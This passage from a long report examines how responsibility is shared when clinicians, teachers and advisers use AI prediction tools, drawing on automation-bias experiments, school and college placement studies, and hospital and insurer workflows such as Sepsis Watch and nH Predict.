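The last column of the table shows *calibration*, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and Liu and Wu converted this to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 6 becomes 0.83. They scored a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then took the difference between that score and the converted confidence rating. A physician who rates their confidence 6 is therefore off by 0.17 if the diagnosis is right and by 0.83 if it is wrong.

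The figures in the table look too low to be averages of such single-case gaps. The dynamic group got more than a quarter of its cases wrong, so to average 0.040 its members would have needed almost no confidence in the wrong diagnoses they submitted. The figures probably come from comparing each physician's average confidence with the share of cases they got right. If so, the dynamic group was off by about 4 percentage points and the equal group by about 38. Since the equal group was right only half the time, it was almost certainly overconfident. The equal group's difference from the control group is much too large to be due to chance (P<.001), and is the best evidence in the experiment that sharing responsibility can do harm.

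But it isn't clear that diffusion of responsibility caused the harm. Liu and Wu offer it only as a plausible explanation, and they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The closest thing they measured was how much credit physicians gave themselves. Physicians in the equal group took less credit than those in the control group and found the work less demanding, which fits the idea that they were relying on the AI. But physicians in the dynamic group, which did best, also took less credit and found the work less demanding than the control group did.

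The two groups also agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses about equally often, and all four groups started out about equally accurate. If the results are right, the dynamic group must have been much better at choosing when to follow the AI. This is hard to judge because Liu and Wu don't report how often the AI's advice was correct. Language models usually do well on licensing exam questions, so it is odd that the equal group followed the advice more than the control group did but still seemed to end up less accurate.

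The reminders may also have worked largely because of their timing, since they came when a physician had the most reason to think again. A neutral message that didn't mention responsibility ("Please check this one") might have worked just as well, but no group received one.

The physicians knew which statement they had read, and no patient or licence was at stake. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might start ignoring the reminders after seeing them for months.

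The experiment's most important limitation for hospitals and schools is that each physician worked alone and shared responsibility with a company they would never meet. A ward doctor who shares responsibility with a kidney specialist might be less careful because the specialist may catch a mistake, or more careful because it could be embarrassing if she did. The experiment therefore can't predict what happens when two doctors share responsibility.

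### Pairs of people watching a machine

Researchers have studied pairs for longer, mostly with simple machines. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would prevent automation bias. Forty-eight students used a flight simulator alone, and another 96 used it in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that its automated aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

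This is a poor result for the pairs. If one person misses 31% of the unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. But the partner may have been busy rather than lazy. The "co-pilot" had to solve 75 multiplication problems while watching the gauges, and only the "pilot" could press the buttons.

In the same experiment, warning students about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help. Liu and Wu's reminders may have worked better because they appeared only when there was a disagreement, whereas a warning on every output does not help the user tell which ones to doubt.

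A 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers is also relevant to Liu and Wu's full-responsibility group. Making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check things, so this result doesn't show that hospitals should make doctors feel accountable.

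These studies are more than 25 years old, and the aid in the simulator only gave short alerts. Later experiments measured people's effort more directly. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people cross-checked an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. According to Cymek's later summary, people in pairs cross-checked so much less than people working alone that the two partners together did not check significantly more of the automated decisions than one person. This is close to the example of the relaxed pharmacists, though the pair still did no worse than one person.

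In other experiments, pairs did much better. Cymek asked people to search blurred images for a rare letter E, a task that imitates reading mammograms. They used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, so Cymek could record how long they searched and how much of each image they uncovered. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither of them reduced their effort. People working alone found about 40% of the targets. At that rate, two people working independently should find about 64% between them, and the teams found 71%.

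In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see scripted marks that they thought came from their partner. The marks were correct and complete for three quarters of the session. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Then the marks stopped, as if the partner had become tired or distracted. The second inspectors found 3.1 of the next nine targets, about the same as people working alone (3.2). Together, the two inspectors found 6.1.

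The first inspectors knew someone would see their work, and if anything they tried harder than people working alone. So a pair with a careful first inspector is unlikely to catch fewer errors than one person, even if the second inspector relaxes.

Cymek's subjects had nothing else to do, which probably helped. In an earlier study she describes, people checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who could see a reliable partner's results cut their effort considerably, though the teams still found more defects than people working alone. A hospital ward is more like this earlier study than Cymek's. In interview studies she cites, health care staff said that double-checking drug doses can make people feel less responsible, and that people defer to authority and skip checks when short of time.

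### Checking after a robot

A person who reviews an AI tool's output acts as the second inspector, after a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this arrangement with 42 students who looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers left five of the 96 defects unmarked, all in the last quarter of the session.

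The students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for the students who worked alone. Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. They also said they felt equally responsible and tried equally hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw.

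If so, a hospital would have to plant errors and see who finds them, because it couldn't detect the problem by recording how long doctors spend on each output or by asking whether they feel responsible. But the difference of one defect is only just statistically significant, and it may reflect trust in the robot more than a feeling that checking was someone else's job.

The students still caught more defects with the robot's help. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the students found 3.3 more on average, for a combined total of about 98%, compared with 80% for students working alone. If the students working after the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, the total would have been about 99%. A reliable machine can therefore make the combined result much better even if it makes people less careful, but a patient whose problem the machine misses is then less likely to have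 it caught by a person.

### Groups that decide together

Several people may instead discuss an AI tool's output and settle on one decision, as a tumour board does. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people recruited online. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that some American courts have used. Groups discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed.

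Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, not a significant difference, but groups followed the algorithm more often. They went along with it 68% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 53% for individuals, and rejected it 24% of the time when it was right, compared with 37% for individuals.

One possible reason for this, based on the chat logs, is that some groups used the algorithm as a tiebreaker when they couldn't agree. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one member wrote. A counsellor and a teacher who disagree about a student might easily do the same. The AI's recommendation would then decide the placement, even though the school thinks two people are checking the AI.

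Whether this is harmful depends on how accurate the AI is. COMPAS was right in only 57% of the cases that Chiang and colleagues used. If groups and individuals each followed a tool that was right 90% of the time as often as they followed COMPAS, groups would be right about 72% of the time and individuals about 61%, so the groups' greater reliance on the tool would be an advantage. These figures are illustrative, since people would probably rely more on a better tool.

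Chiang and colleagues also asked subjects to divide the credit or blame for each decision. When the decision was right, group members gave themselves less credit than individuals did, and gave the algorithm more. When it was wrong, there was no significant difference. This does not rule out diffusion of responsibility, because the researchers adjusted the answers for the number of parties. A score of 1 meant taking half of the blame for someone working alone with the algorithm, but a third for someone with teammates. A person who felt less responsible just because there were more people to share the blame would therefore get the same score as someone working alone.

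A more recent experiment, by contrast, found less automation bias in groups. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), 22 students worked on logic puzzles alone with a simulated AI, and 24 others worked on them with the AI in six groups of four. The AI was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles. Students in groups were less likely than those working alone to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In their final answers, the groups got 75% to 79% of the puzzles right, and the individuals got 69%.

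Six groups is a very small sample, but both results may be right. A student who solves a logic puzzle can usually prove the answer to the others, but nobody in a chat room can prove that a stranger will reoffend, so the group has less basis for disagreeing with the algorithm. Natali and colleagues also had every student answer privately before the discussion, so each group started with four opinions of its own.

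Clinical and school decisions include some questions with provable answers and some without. A pharmacist can show a colleague that the tool used the wrong weight for a patient. A teacher who believes that a student will cope with a harder course can't prove it in the same way, so her group may be more inclined to defer to the tool.

### Why there is so little evidence about groups

None of these experiments gave several doctors or teachers the same output and varied how they shared responsibility for it. One reason is the difficulty of getting enough people together at the same time. Liu and Wu would have needed 288 physicians to have 24 groups of three in each of their four conditions. Even online, Chiang and colleagues struggled to keep groups of three together. Of their 92 groups, 43 ended up with two people, and another 22 people worked alone because their groups never formed.

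Field studies have a different problem because organisations rarely let researchers decide who works alone. *Better Together?* (2025) reports an experiment in child protection, where teams made decisions with the help of an algorithm. The researchers couldn't compare teams with individuals directly, so they looked at how the algorithm's benefits varied with daily team size. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, since a team may be small because the day is quiet or because staff are ill.

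There is also less research than there appears to be, because authors use "team" loosely. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on people working with AI and recorded who took part in each. In 27, the "team" was one person and one AI, but 14 of these still described their results with words such as "teamwork", "collaboration" or "coordination".

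For example, one paper with "human-AI collaboration" in its title studies endoscopists who each watched videos with AI support. It is useful evidence about how doctors take advice from an AI, but grouping it with Bienefeld and colleagues' study of four-person intensive care teams would give a misleading picture of how clinicians work with one another.

Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a second person's agreement was an independent check.

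It was also often unclear who had authority. When two of the audit's coders independently recorded who had it in 15 of the papers, they agreed on only a third, although the coding scheme may have caused some of the disagreement.

Shi and colleagues chose papers to cover a variety of arrangements, so their counts don't show how common each problem is in the field. They searched specifically for clinical and educational studies to fill gaps in their sample, but after reading the full texts, they classified only five of the 86 papers as studies of clinical or similar expert-client work and two as studies of instructional groups.

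## Who decides when a school or college places a student?

A good placement usually depends on more facts than any one participant has. The teacher has watched the student work. The counsellor knows which courses fit the timetable and lead to graduation, and an administrator knows how many places and teachers the school has. Parents may know about an illness or a house move that the school hasn't been told about. The student knows what they want to study and how hard they are willing to work. The company that supplies an AI tool knows how the tool weighs a test score, and may keep that secret.

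The person who knows the most about a student doesn't always get to decide the placement. In US special education, federal rules make parents members of the group that chooses the placement. In ordinary course placement, the most important choice is often the cut-off score, which administrators or faculty set before they meet the student.

### The group that places a child with a disability

A child who gets special education in an American public school has an individualized education program (IEP), a written plan of goals, teaching and services. The child's placement may be an ordinary classroom with extra help, a separate class or a special school. The U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.116(a)* requires the placement to be chosen by a group that includes the parents and other people who know the child, understand what the evaluation results mean and know which placements are available.

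Membership in the group therefore depends on knowledge as well as rank. A class teacher might know the child, a school psychologist the test results, and an administrator the available classes. If a district used an AI tool's score in its evaluation, someone in the group should be able to explain what the score means for this child.

A school can't easily leave parents out of the placement decision. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the school must offer a phone or video call if neither parent can come to the meeting. The group may decide without them only if the school can't get them to take part, and the school must keep a record of its attempts.

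The group is supposed to work towards consensus but doesn't always reach it. OSPI (2023), Washington State's education agency, wrote in one decision that a team should not settle the matter by majority vote and that no member has a veto. The school district has ultimate responsibility, so it decides, and it must then tell the parents in writing what it proposes or refuses to do.

The Arizona Department of Education quotes a federal letter from 2010 that says much the same. The department says parents cannot block a plan they disagree with. They can ask for an impartial hearing or file a complaint with the state.

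The parents thus have guaranteed influence and a right to challenge the result, while the district makes the decision. This may disappoint parents who thought that being in the group gave them an equal say. But it is much clearer who has to answer for the placement than it would be if eight people had voted on it.

The rules also cover timing. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction advises schools to send the written notice after the team has decided, because an earlier notice could suggest that the school had decided without the parents. In a decision on a parent's complaint, the department says a district may not decide in advance anything that is the team's responsibility. Consultation has to come before the placement, as the teacher T5 wanted for computer science courses.

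Parents can lose a placement dispute even when the district consulted them in time. In a California case published by the California Department of General Services, a mother attended three meetings between February and April 2016, where she asked questions and contributed to the discussion. The district's final offer was not what the parents preferred. The decision held that the district had not predetermined the placement, because it had considered her input before making the offer. A district that considers parents' views and disagrees is in a much stronger position than one that ignores them, even if both would have chosen the same class.

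### If an AI tool drafts the plan

Staff often write a draft before these meetings. The Wyoming Department of Education (2012) cites a 1990 federal letter that allows a district to bring an incomplete draft to the meeting, but only for discussion and not as a finished plan.

The letter is much older than language models, but this rule applies no matter who or what wrote the draft. An AI tool, however, can produce a complete-looking plan, including a placement, in a minute. Suppose a special education teacher pastes in a boy's test results the night before the meeting, and the tool drafts a plan that places him in a separate reading class. The psychologist reads it the next morning and agrees. At the meeting, the parents see a polished document that two professionals support, and may reasonably think the school has already decided.

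The school could avoid giving this impression by asking the parents and the class teacher what they think the boy needs before anyone reads the draft, and by leaving the placement blank until the meeting. It should also tell the parents which parts the AI tool wrote. Otherwise they can't tell whether a sentence about their son comes from someone who has met him.

### Wake County's 70% rule

Most students have no such group. In Wake County, North Carolina, the school district used to leave middle-school maths placement largely to its schools. In 2009–10, only 30% of eighth graders took Algebra I, the course that leads to college-preparatory maths. Black, Hispanic and low-income students were less likely to be in the faster classes than other students with similar skills.

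From 2010, the district instead used a prediction from the software company SAS, which estimated each student's chance of passing the state algebra exam from all their earlier state test scores. If the chance was at least 70%, the district recommended the student for the accelerated track. SAS did not publish its model. Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues (2017), in *Objective course placement and college readiness*, followed the first students affected.

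The model ranked the students, but the district chose the 70% threshold, and about four in five students were above it. A 90% threshold would have let in far fewer students with the same model, so the district made a large part of every student's placement decision when it chose the threshold.

The rule left families some choice. About 36% of students just above the cutoff took the accelerated course in seventh grade, compared with 12% of those just below it. Most students who barely qualified didn't take the course, and Dougherty and colleagues think this was mainly because students and families opted out. Evidence from the time suggests that schools ignoring the rule accounted for fewer than 5% of the exceptions. Families therefore influenced placement mainly by refusing a recommendation after it was made. By 2012–13, nearly all eligible students were in accelerated maths.

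Within two years, the share of middle-school students in accelerated maths rose from 40% to nearly 70%. An earlier paper, *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2015), found that placement came to depend more on skill and less on income and race. Among the most recent students with similar skills, the income gap was a third of its former size and the racial gap was no longer statistically significant. Large gaps remained overall because fewer low-income, black and Hispanic students reached the threshold.

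To find out whether acceleration helped, Dougherty and colleagues compared students just above and just below the threshold, as the Stanford researchers did with patients' risk scores. The comparison covers only students near the threshold, who were at about the 20th percentile of the district. Acceleration had no clear effect on their test scores in the short run. They mostly passed the harder courses, but with Cs and Ds. About a third of those still on the fast track left it each year.

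Even so, acceleration raised the share of students who took Precalculus by eleventh grade by about 14 percentage points, and the share who intended to go to a four-year college by more than 20. The students' new classmates were also much better at maths, which may explain part of these gains.

The gain in Precalculus went almost entirely to girls and to students who were not from low-income families. This is disappointing because the district designed the policy partly to help low-income students. The rule admitted more of them but did not give them a tutor or a quiet place to study.

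### A trial at seven New York colleges

American community colleges make a similar decision when they place new students in either college-level maths and English or remedial courses, which the colleges call developmental. Many colleges used to decide this with one placement test. *Multiple measures assessment* adds other information, such as high school grades.

*The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges* (Kopko and Daniels, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 12,796 students at seven State University of New York colleges. The colleges placed one group of students by test score alone. For the other group, an algorithm combined test scores, high school grades, the time since graduation and other measures to predict whether a student would succeed in the college-level course. Faculty at each college then chose the cut-off.

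The staff thus weighed in advance, for students in general, the benefit of letting more people into college-level courses against the harm of putting someone in a course that was too hard. Maths faculty were more cautious than English faculty. As a result, the new system moved 16% of students up into college-level maths and 44% into college-level English. It also moved 10% down in maths and 7% down in English.

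The table focuses on students whose placement changed, because everyone else would have had the same placement under either system. It gives the share who had completed a college-level course in the subject, with a grade of C or higher, after nine terms. The comparison students had similar scores but kept the placement the test gave them.

| Effect of the algorithm on placement | Placed by the algorithm | Placed by the test alone |
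|---|---|---|
| Moved up in maths | 48% | 39% |
| Moved up in English | 55% | 46% |
| Moved down in maths | 40% | 45% |
| Moved down in English | 39% | 45% |

Students who moved up did better, and students who moved down did worse. Accurate placement by the algorithm would explain the first result but not the second, because a remedial course should have helped students who needed it. Kopko and Daniels conclude that access to the college-level course mattered more than accurate placement.

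The results for students who moved down are less certain, since by the ninth term they were significant only at the 10% level. But another comparison supports the same conclusion. Among students near the line who eventually enrolled in college-level maths, about 70% of those the algorithm had moved up completed it, compared with 72% of those who started in a remedial course. The remedial course seems to have done little to help students pass college-level maths, and mainly made them less likely to reach it.

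The journal version, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (2025), likewise warns that standalone remedial courses can harm students. But about half of the students who moved up still hadn't completed the course after four and a half years, and the new system did not narrow the gaps between racial or income groups. Across all students, including those whose placement stayed the same, the gain in maths completion did not last beyond the first term.

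A college may be able to get these benefits without an algorithm. MDRC's *Lessons From Two Experimental Studies of Multiple Measures Assessment* (2022) compares the New York trial with one in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where faculty set cut-offs on individual measures. About 15% of students there moved up in each subject, and that trial found positive effects in both subjects for every demographic group.

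A cautious cut-off is easy to overlook as a cause of harm. A counsellor who kept one able student out of college maths might have to explain the decision to the student's parents, but a committee that sets the cut-off five points too high can keep out hundreds of students without meeting any of them. Dennis Thompson would want to name the committee members as responsible, since they designed the procedure.

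### What advisers add to a score

Georgia State University is the best-known user of algorithms in college advising. In a trial that began in 2016, it randomly assigned 520 new students to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary ones. The trained advisers reviewed each student's degree plan regularly and used software that predicted how much support the student would need. After four years, their students' grades averaged 0.16 points higher and they had earned about six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

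Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, wanted to know how much the advisers had contributed. They had logs of 5,269 meetings, in which advisers ticked which of 20 actions they had taken, such as correcting a student's schedule. Their test works roughly like this:

1. Pair up students whose records look almost the same to a computer, with similar school grades, test scores and family finances.
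2. Within each pair, randomly swap the actions that the advisers took, and repeat this many times.
3. Check whether the real actions are more closely related to the students' later results than the swapped ones. If they are, either the advisers knew something that wasn't in the records, or the actions themselves changed the results, or both.

Five of the 20 kinds of action passed the test. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers "plausibly" targeted two thirds of their actions using information that an algorithm didn't have.

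That estimate is generous because it counts every action of any type that passed the test. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data like these can't establish expertise on their own, and they point out other explanations. For example, students who ask for help with next term's schedule probably already intend to come back. The researchers also had no record of the software's actual predictions. And a computer could have had some of the advisers' information. The advisers' most common reason for telling a student to make an appointment was that the student had missed one or never made one, which software could easily record.

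The advisers' notes are more convincing. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another was at college mainly because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go. That student had promised to give it a real try for a year, so the adviser looked for classes that might inspire them. Advisers also learned about credits students had earned elsewhere that were missing from the university's records. Software could store any of these facts, but somebody would have to find them out first, and a student may only mention them to a person they trust.

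In this workflow, the adviser sees the score, then talks to the student before recommending anything. The student can also disagree. One student wanted a break from maths, but the adviser thought this would put them behind and persuaded them to take the course. Another felt uncomfortable in a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer instead, and the adviser supported withdrawing. Both students had the same kind of problem on paper, but their conversations with the adviser led to different recommendations.

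The trial doesn't show that the software caused the improvement. The trained advisers had about 150 students each instead of the university's usual 300 or so, so their students also got more attention. None of the ten other institutions in the wider trial had significant gains. Some had trouble keeping advisers or giving each student a main adviser from a central office. A college that buys the software to employ fewer advisers should not expect Georgia State's results.

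### A college forecast for twelve-year-olds

Designers of such tools have given school counsellors less attention. *Guidance Counselor Reports of the ASSISTments College Prediction Model (ACPM)* (Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes reports that the researchers developed with four middle-school counsellors. The reports used data from an online maths tutor to predict whether each student would go to college. The prediction model was based on the records of 3,747 students who had used the tutor years earlier.

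The model was only modestly accurate. Given one student who went to college and one who didn't, it would rank them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The designers therefore showed a coloured band, such as 40–60%, instead of an exact figure. Next to it they listed the student's practice, care, interest and other habits to give a counsellor something to discuss.

When a column was labelled "boredom", counsellors sometimes misread a green mark as meaning that the student was very bored. The designers fixed this by changing the label to "interest level". The model itself could mislead counsellors in a less obvious way, because boredom and confusion slightly *raised* the forecast once the student's knowledge was taken into account. Ocumpaugh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not describe causes, so a counsellor can't safely treat it as a list of things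 to fix.

One counsellor said he would first look up the students he knew best, to understand what the data meant. Several worried about labelling children too early. They wanted to use the reports to set goals, not to place students. But a counsellor who has seen "20–40%" next to a girl's name may find that figure hard to forget when the girl asks for a harder maths course.

The researchers consulted users before the tool was finished, which probably improved it. But some American schools have 800 students per counsellor, and a counsellor with that many may know very few of them well enough to question a forecast. The teachers who do know them would see the forecast only if the counsellor passed it on. The project had not yet tested whether the reports helped any students.

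### Who acts on a warning flag?

Many colleges now use early-warning systems, which flag students who seem likely to fail or drop out. A flag can lead to a placement if somebody responds by moving the student to an easier course. It may also concern several offices, since the adviser could change the student's schedule, the financial aid office could sort out a missing payment, and the lecturer could offer help with the course.

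Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, give an imaginary example with 1,000 students, 50 of whom will fail a physics exam. A system flags 80 students as likely to fail. Only 30 of them do, so a flag is right 37.5% of the time, and the system misses the other 20 students who fail. It is still "93% accurate" overall, because most students pass and it correctly predicts this for 900 of them.

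If three offices receive every flag and each contacts every flagged student, they will make 240 contacts, 150 of them with students who would have passed anyway. If each office assumes that another will do it, nobody contacts the 30 flagged students who need help. In both cases, the 20 students without a flag depend on a lecturer or friend noticing that something is wrong.

*This is not a data problem* (McConvey and Guha, 2024) describes a system with unclear ownership at Centennial College in Ontario, Canada. One data scientist built the model, using software that chose the algorithm automatically. Advisers see each student marked red, yellow or green, but not the predicted probability. They are expected to work out why a student is marked red and what to do about it.

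McConvey and Guha interviewed 33 people, including students, managers and professors. A director whose team uses the scores said, "we own the project, but they own the mathematics". The team could do nothing about a wrong score without the data office. The data scientist would say only that the model's accuracy was "more than half".

Before students arrive, the score depends mostly on their age, their programme and the season they applied in. This surprised the advising team, who had long had their own ways of spotting students at risk. They couldn't explain why those three facts mattered, so they couldn't design help around them, but the director still found the result "hard to argue with".

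The lecturers had even less say. The data scientist did not involve them in designing the model, although it predicts success in their courses, and no one consulted them before or after it flagged a student. A professor who had worked there since 2014 could only guess which data systems the college used. This evidence comes from one college, where McConvey is an employee. Only three of the interviewees were professors, so other professors may have known more.

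Georgia State has a simpler arrangement. According to The EDU Ledger's *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble* (2026), its system produces more than 100,000 alerts a year and sends each one first to the student's own adviser. The adviser decides whether to call, meet, text or send a routine email. "AI never responds to alerts," says Timothy Renick, who runs the university's student success institute.

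Sending the flag to one named person stops offices from waiting for each other to act. It doesn't prevent all duplication, because another office may already be dealing with the same problem. In the advisers' notes from the trial, one adviser phoned a student who had missed an appointment and learned that the student was busy with the financial aid office, which had sent a refund to the wrong bank. The adviser could have learned this from a shared record of what each office had done, though the student may have needed the conversation anyway.

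The adviser also needs enough time. With 400 students, a common load at large public universities, one person can't look into every flag, so naming that person as responsible will mostly determine whom to blame. Vendors offer to automate the response. EAB, whose platform Georgia State used for its original system, now sells an assistant that it says "launches the right next step autonomously". Other products message students directly. These tools would get more students a quick response, but if the assistant urges a student to drop a course, the adviser may find out only after the student's schedule has changed.

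### Should a trained person always have the last word?

Kieser and colleagues argue that trained people should keep the final decision whenever the stakes are high. They think people are better than AI systems at identifying relevant information and using it in ways that do little harm. An AI tool might suggest courses, for example, but the student should choose. European law also requires human oversight of most AI systems in education.

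The notes from Georgia State and the case of the girl who writes games at home support this view. But Kieser and colleagues make an argument without testing whether teachers place students well, and the history of Wake County is a reason for doubt. When staff there had more discretion, they overlooked students who could have managed the faster course, and those students were disproportionately poor, black or Hispanic.

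If "similar skills" meant similar test scores, teachers may have known other things about these students, which could explain some individual decisions. It is a less plausible explanation for a whole pattern that followed income and race, especially as many more students then took the faster course and generally passed.

The case against discretion also has a weakness, however, because neither the Wake County study nor the New York trial compared staff with an algorithm while holding the number of places fixed. Wake County's objective rule also let in many more students, so some of the gap might have closed if teachers had simply been told to fill twice as many places. In New York, students benefited when the algorithm let them in and seemed to suffer when it kept them out, which raises the same doubt about algorithms. Both studies are much better evidence for opening the harder course to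 more students than for letting software choose them.

Staff also used their discretion differently in the two places. In Wake County before 2010, they decided who could enter a course. At Georgia State, advisers mostly decided how to help students who were already enrolled, and the students could say no. An adviser's mistake leads to a wasted meeting or poor advice, but wrongly keeping a student out of a course can shut them out of several years of maths.

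A school could therefore let staff move a student up from the recommended course on their own judgment, but require them to talk with the student and the family before moving anyone down. Kopko and Daniels point out that a college can also design its placement algorithm so that it never moves anyone down.

Such a rule could still be unfair. Parents who know how schools work will ask for exceptions more often, and teachers may notice promise more readily in students who remind them of themselves. The school would have to count who gets moved up, by income and race, and make someone responsible for reviewing the count. It should also ask teachers about every student near the cut-off, not only those whose parents have called.

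## Who decides, and who answers, when clinicians share a patient?

Hospitals place patients around the clock, and the doctor who makes a decision may have gone home before anyone knows how it turned out. Someone outside the facility may also end a patient's stay. For some older Americans, a doctor working for an insurer decides how many days in a nursing facility the insurer will cover, and the family must pay for any additional days.

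*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a hospital, a regulator or a court. It is easiest to assign when one person both controls the decision and answers for it. An American hospital arranged its response to sepsis alerts in roughly this way. In nursing facilities, control and accountability can be much more separate.

### From a sepsis alert to treatment

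Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a tool that predicts sepsis, in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) explains that an earlier alert system had worn staff out with alarms without improving patients' outcomes. The designers therefore sent the new alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who work throughout the building and watch the emergency department remotely.

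The workflow has five steps:

1. The tool takes new data from the hospital record every five minutes. It shows each emergency patient as a coloured card, which is black if the patient already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis and red, orange or yellow if the risk is high, medium or low.
2. A rapid response nurse reads the records of the patients with black and red cards and phones the attending emergency doctor about each of them.
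3. The nurse and the doctor discuss the patient, and they dismiss the alert, put the patient on a watch list or start treatment, depending on the doctor's judgment.
4. Emergency staff order and give all the tests and treatment. The nurse tracks whether they finish the recommended items within three and six hours, and follows up if they don't.
5. If the patient moves to a ward, a note from the nurse tells the new attending doctor about the case, so that the doctor can complete anything left over.

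The nurse can start the conversation, but only the emergency doctor can start the treatment. The same doctor can stop or change it until the patient moves to the ward and another doctor takes over. Nobody can remove a patient from the tool, even temporarily. An early version let users "snooze" a patient for 12 hours, but the designers removed that feature.

The doctor has real control, because he or she can examine the patient. But this allocation is less clear than it looks, because the doctor can't examine the tool's reasoning. Duke's clinical leaders preferred a more accurate model to a more explainable one, partly because sepsis is treated in much the same way whatever its cause.

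Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. The nurses were more enthusiastic than the doctors. One doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures for a patient reliably led to a call from a nurse an hour later. The tool used doctors' orders as data, so a call like this partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. A doctor who took it as an independent second opinion would be counting the same evidence twice.

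Responsibility is least clear when treatment is delayed. Some nurses waited for more information in the record before they felt confident enough to call a doctor. A doctor who was resuscitating someone else might then be unreachable for an hour or two. Suppose a patient's card turns red at 2 p.m., the nurse waits until 3 for a blood result before calling, and the doctor answers at 4:30. The patient has gone two and a half hours without treatment, although nobody decided on that delay.

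The nurse can't overrule the doctor either. One nurse said it would be hard to push for antibiotics because the emergency doctors "don't know who we are". The nurses developed ways to deal with this, such as mentioning a detail from the patient's record early in the call to show they had read it. In *Repairing Innovation*, a study of the same programme, Elish and Watkins argue that installing an AI system breaks existing working relationships, which people then have to repair. Most of this repair work would be missing from a chart of who may order what.

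Another nurse recalled that doctors were suspicious of the first calls and asked whether they were a "lawsuit type of thing". The doctors worried about being sued for malpractice if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. This is one nurse's memory of other people's fears, but the fears make sense because, once Sepsis Watch was in use, there could be a record that a colleague had phoned to warn a doctor about a case the doctor then missed.

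### Who can end a stay in a nursing facility?

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, covers many of them through private plans known as Medicare Advantage. If a patient leaves hospital needing daily nursing or rehabilitation, the plan may cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest insurers, manages these stays through its subsidiary naviHealth, which uses a prediction tool called nH Predict.

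UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, gives the company's account of who does what. The table combines that account with the patient's rights of appeal.

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The facility's clinicians | Treat the patient and document why more days are necessary | Make the insurer pay |
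| nH Predict | Estimate the length of stay and the patient's needs at discharge, based on similar patients | Decide coverage, according to the insurer |
| Care coordinator, often a nurse or physical therapist at naviHealth | Choose when to review the case, and approve more days | Deny them |
| Medical director, a doctor at naviHealth | Approve or deny more days | Direct the patient's treatment |
| Outside reviewers, if the patient appeals | Reverse a denial | Rule out a new denial later |

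In both workflows, a nurse or therapist sees the tool's output first and has to pass the hard decision to a doctor. At Duke, that doctor treats the patient, while at naviHealth, the doctor reviews the patient's clinical information for the insurer.

A denial of coverage doesn't legally force a patient to leave the facility, but the patient must then pay for the care or go without it. The Center for Medicare Advocacy explains that the provider must give the patient written notice of when coverage will end. A family may therefore learn that coverage is ending from the facility, even if its staff think the patient should stay. Medicare Interactive, an information service for patients, notes that patients can ask for a fast appeal.

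The insurer says that medical directors apply Medicare's rules to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The patients suing the insurer allege that the tool made the decisions in place of doctors. The tool could also have influenced decisions without replacing doctors, because the insurer acknowledges that care coordinators use it to help choose review dates.

Suppose nH Predict estimates that a man with a broken hip will need 17 days of rehabilitation, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. A medical director then decides that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. If the review had been on day 23, the patient would probably have had another week of rehabilitation. The medical director may never have seen the estimate, but it affected when the patient went home. The tool would then have influenced the decision without having the authority to make it, like the teacher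 whom a school counsellor consults.

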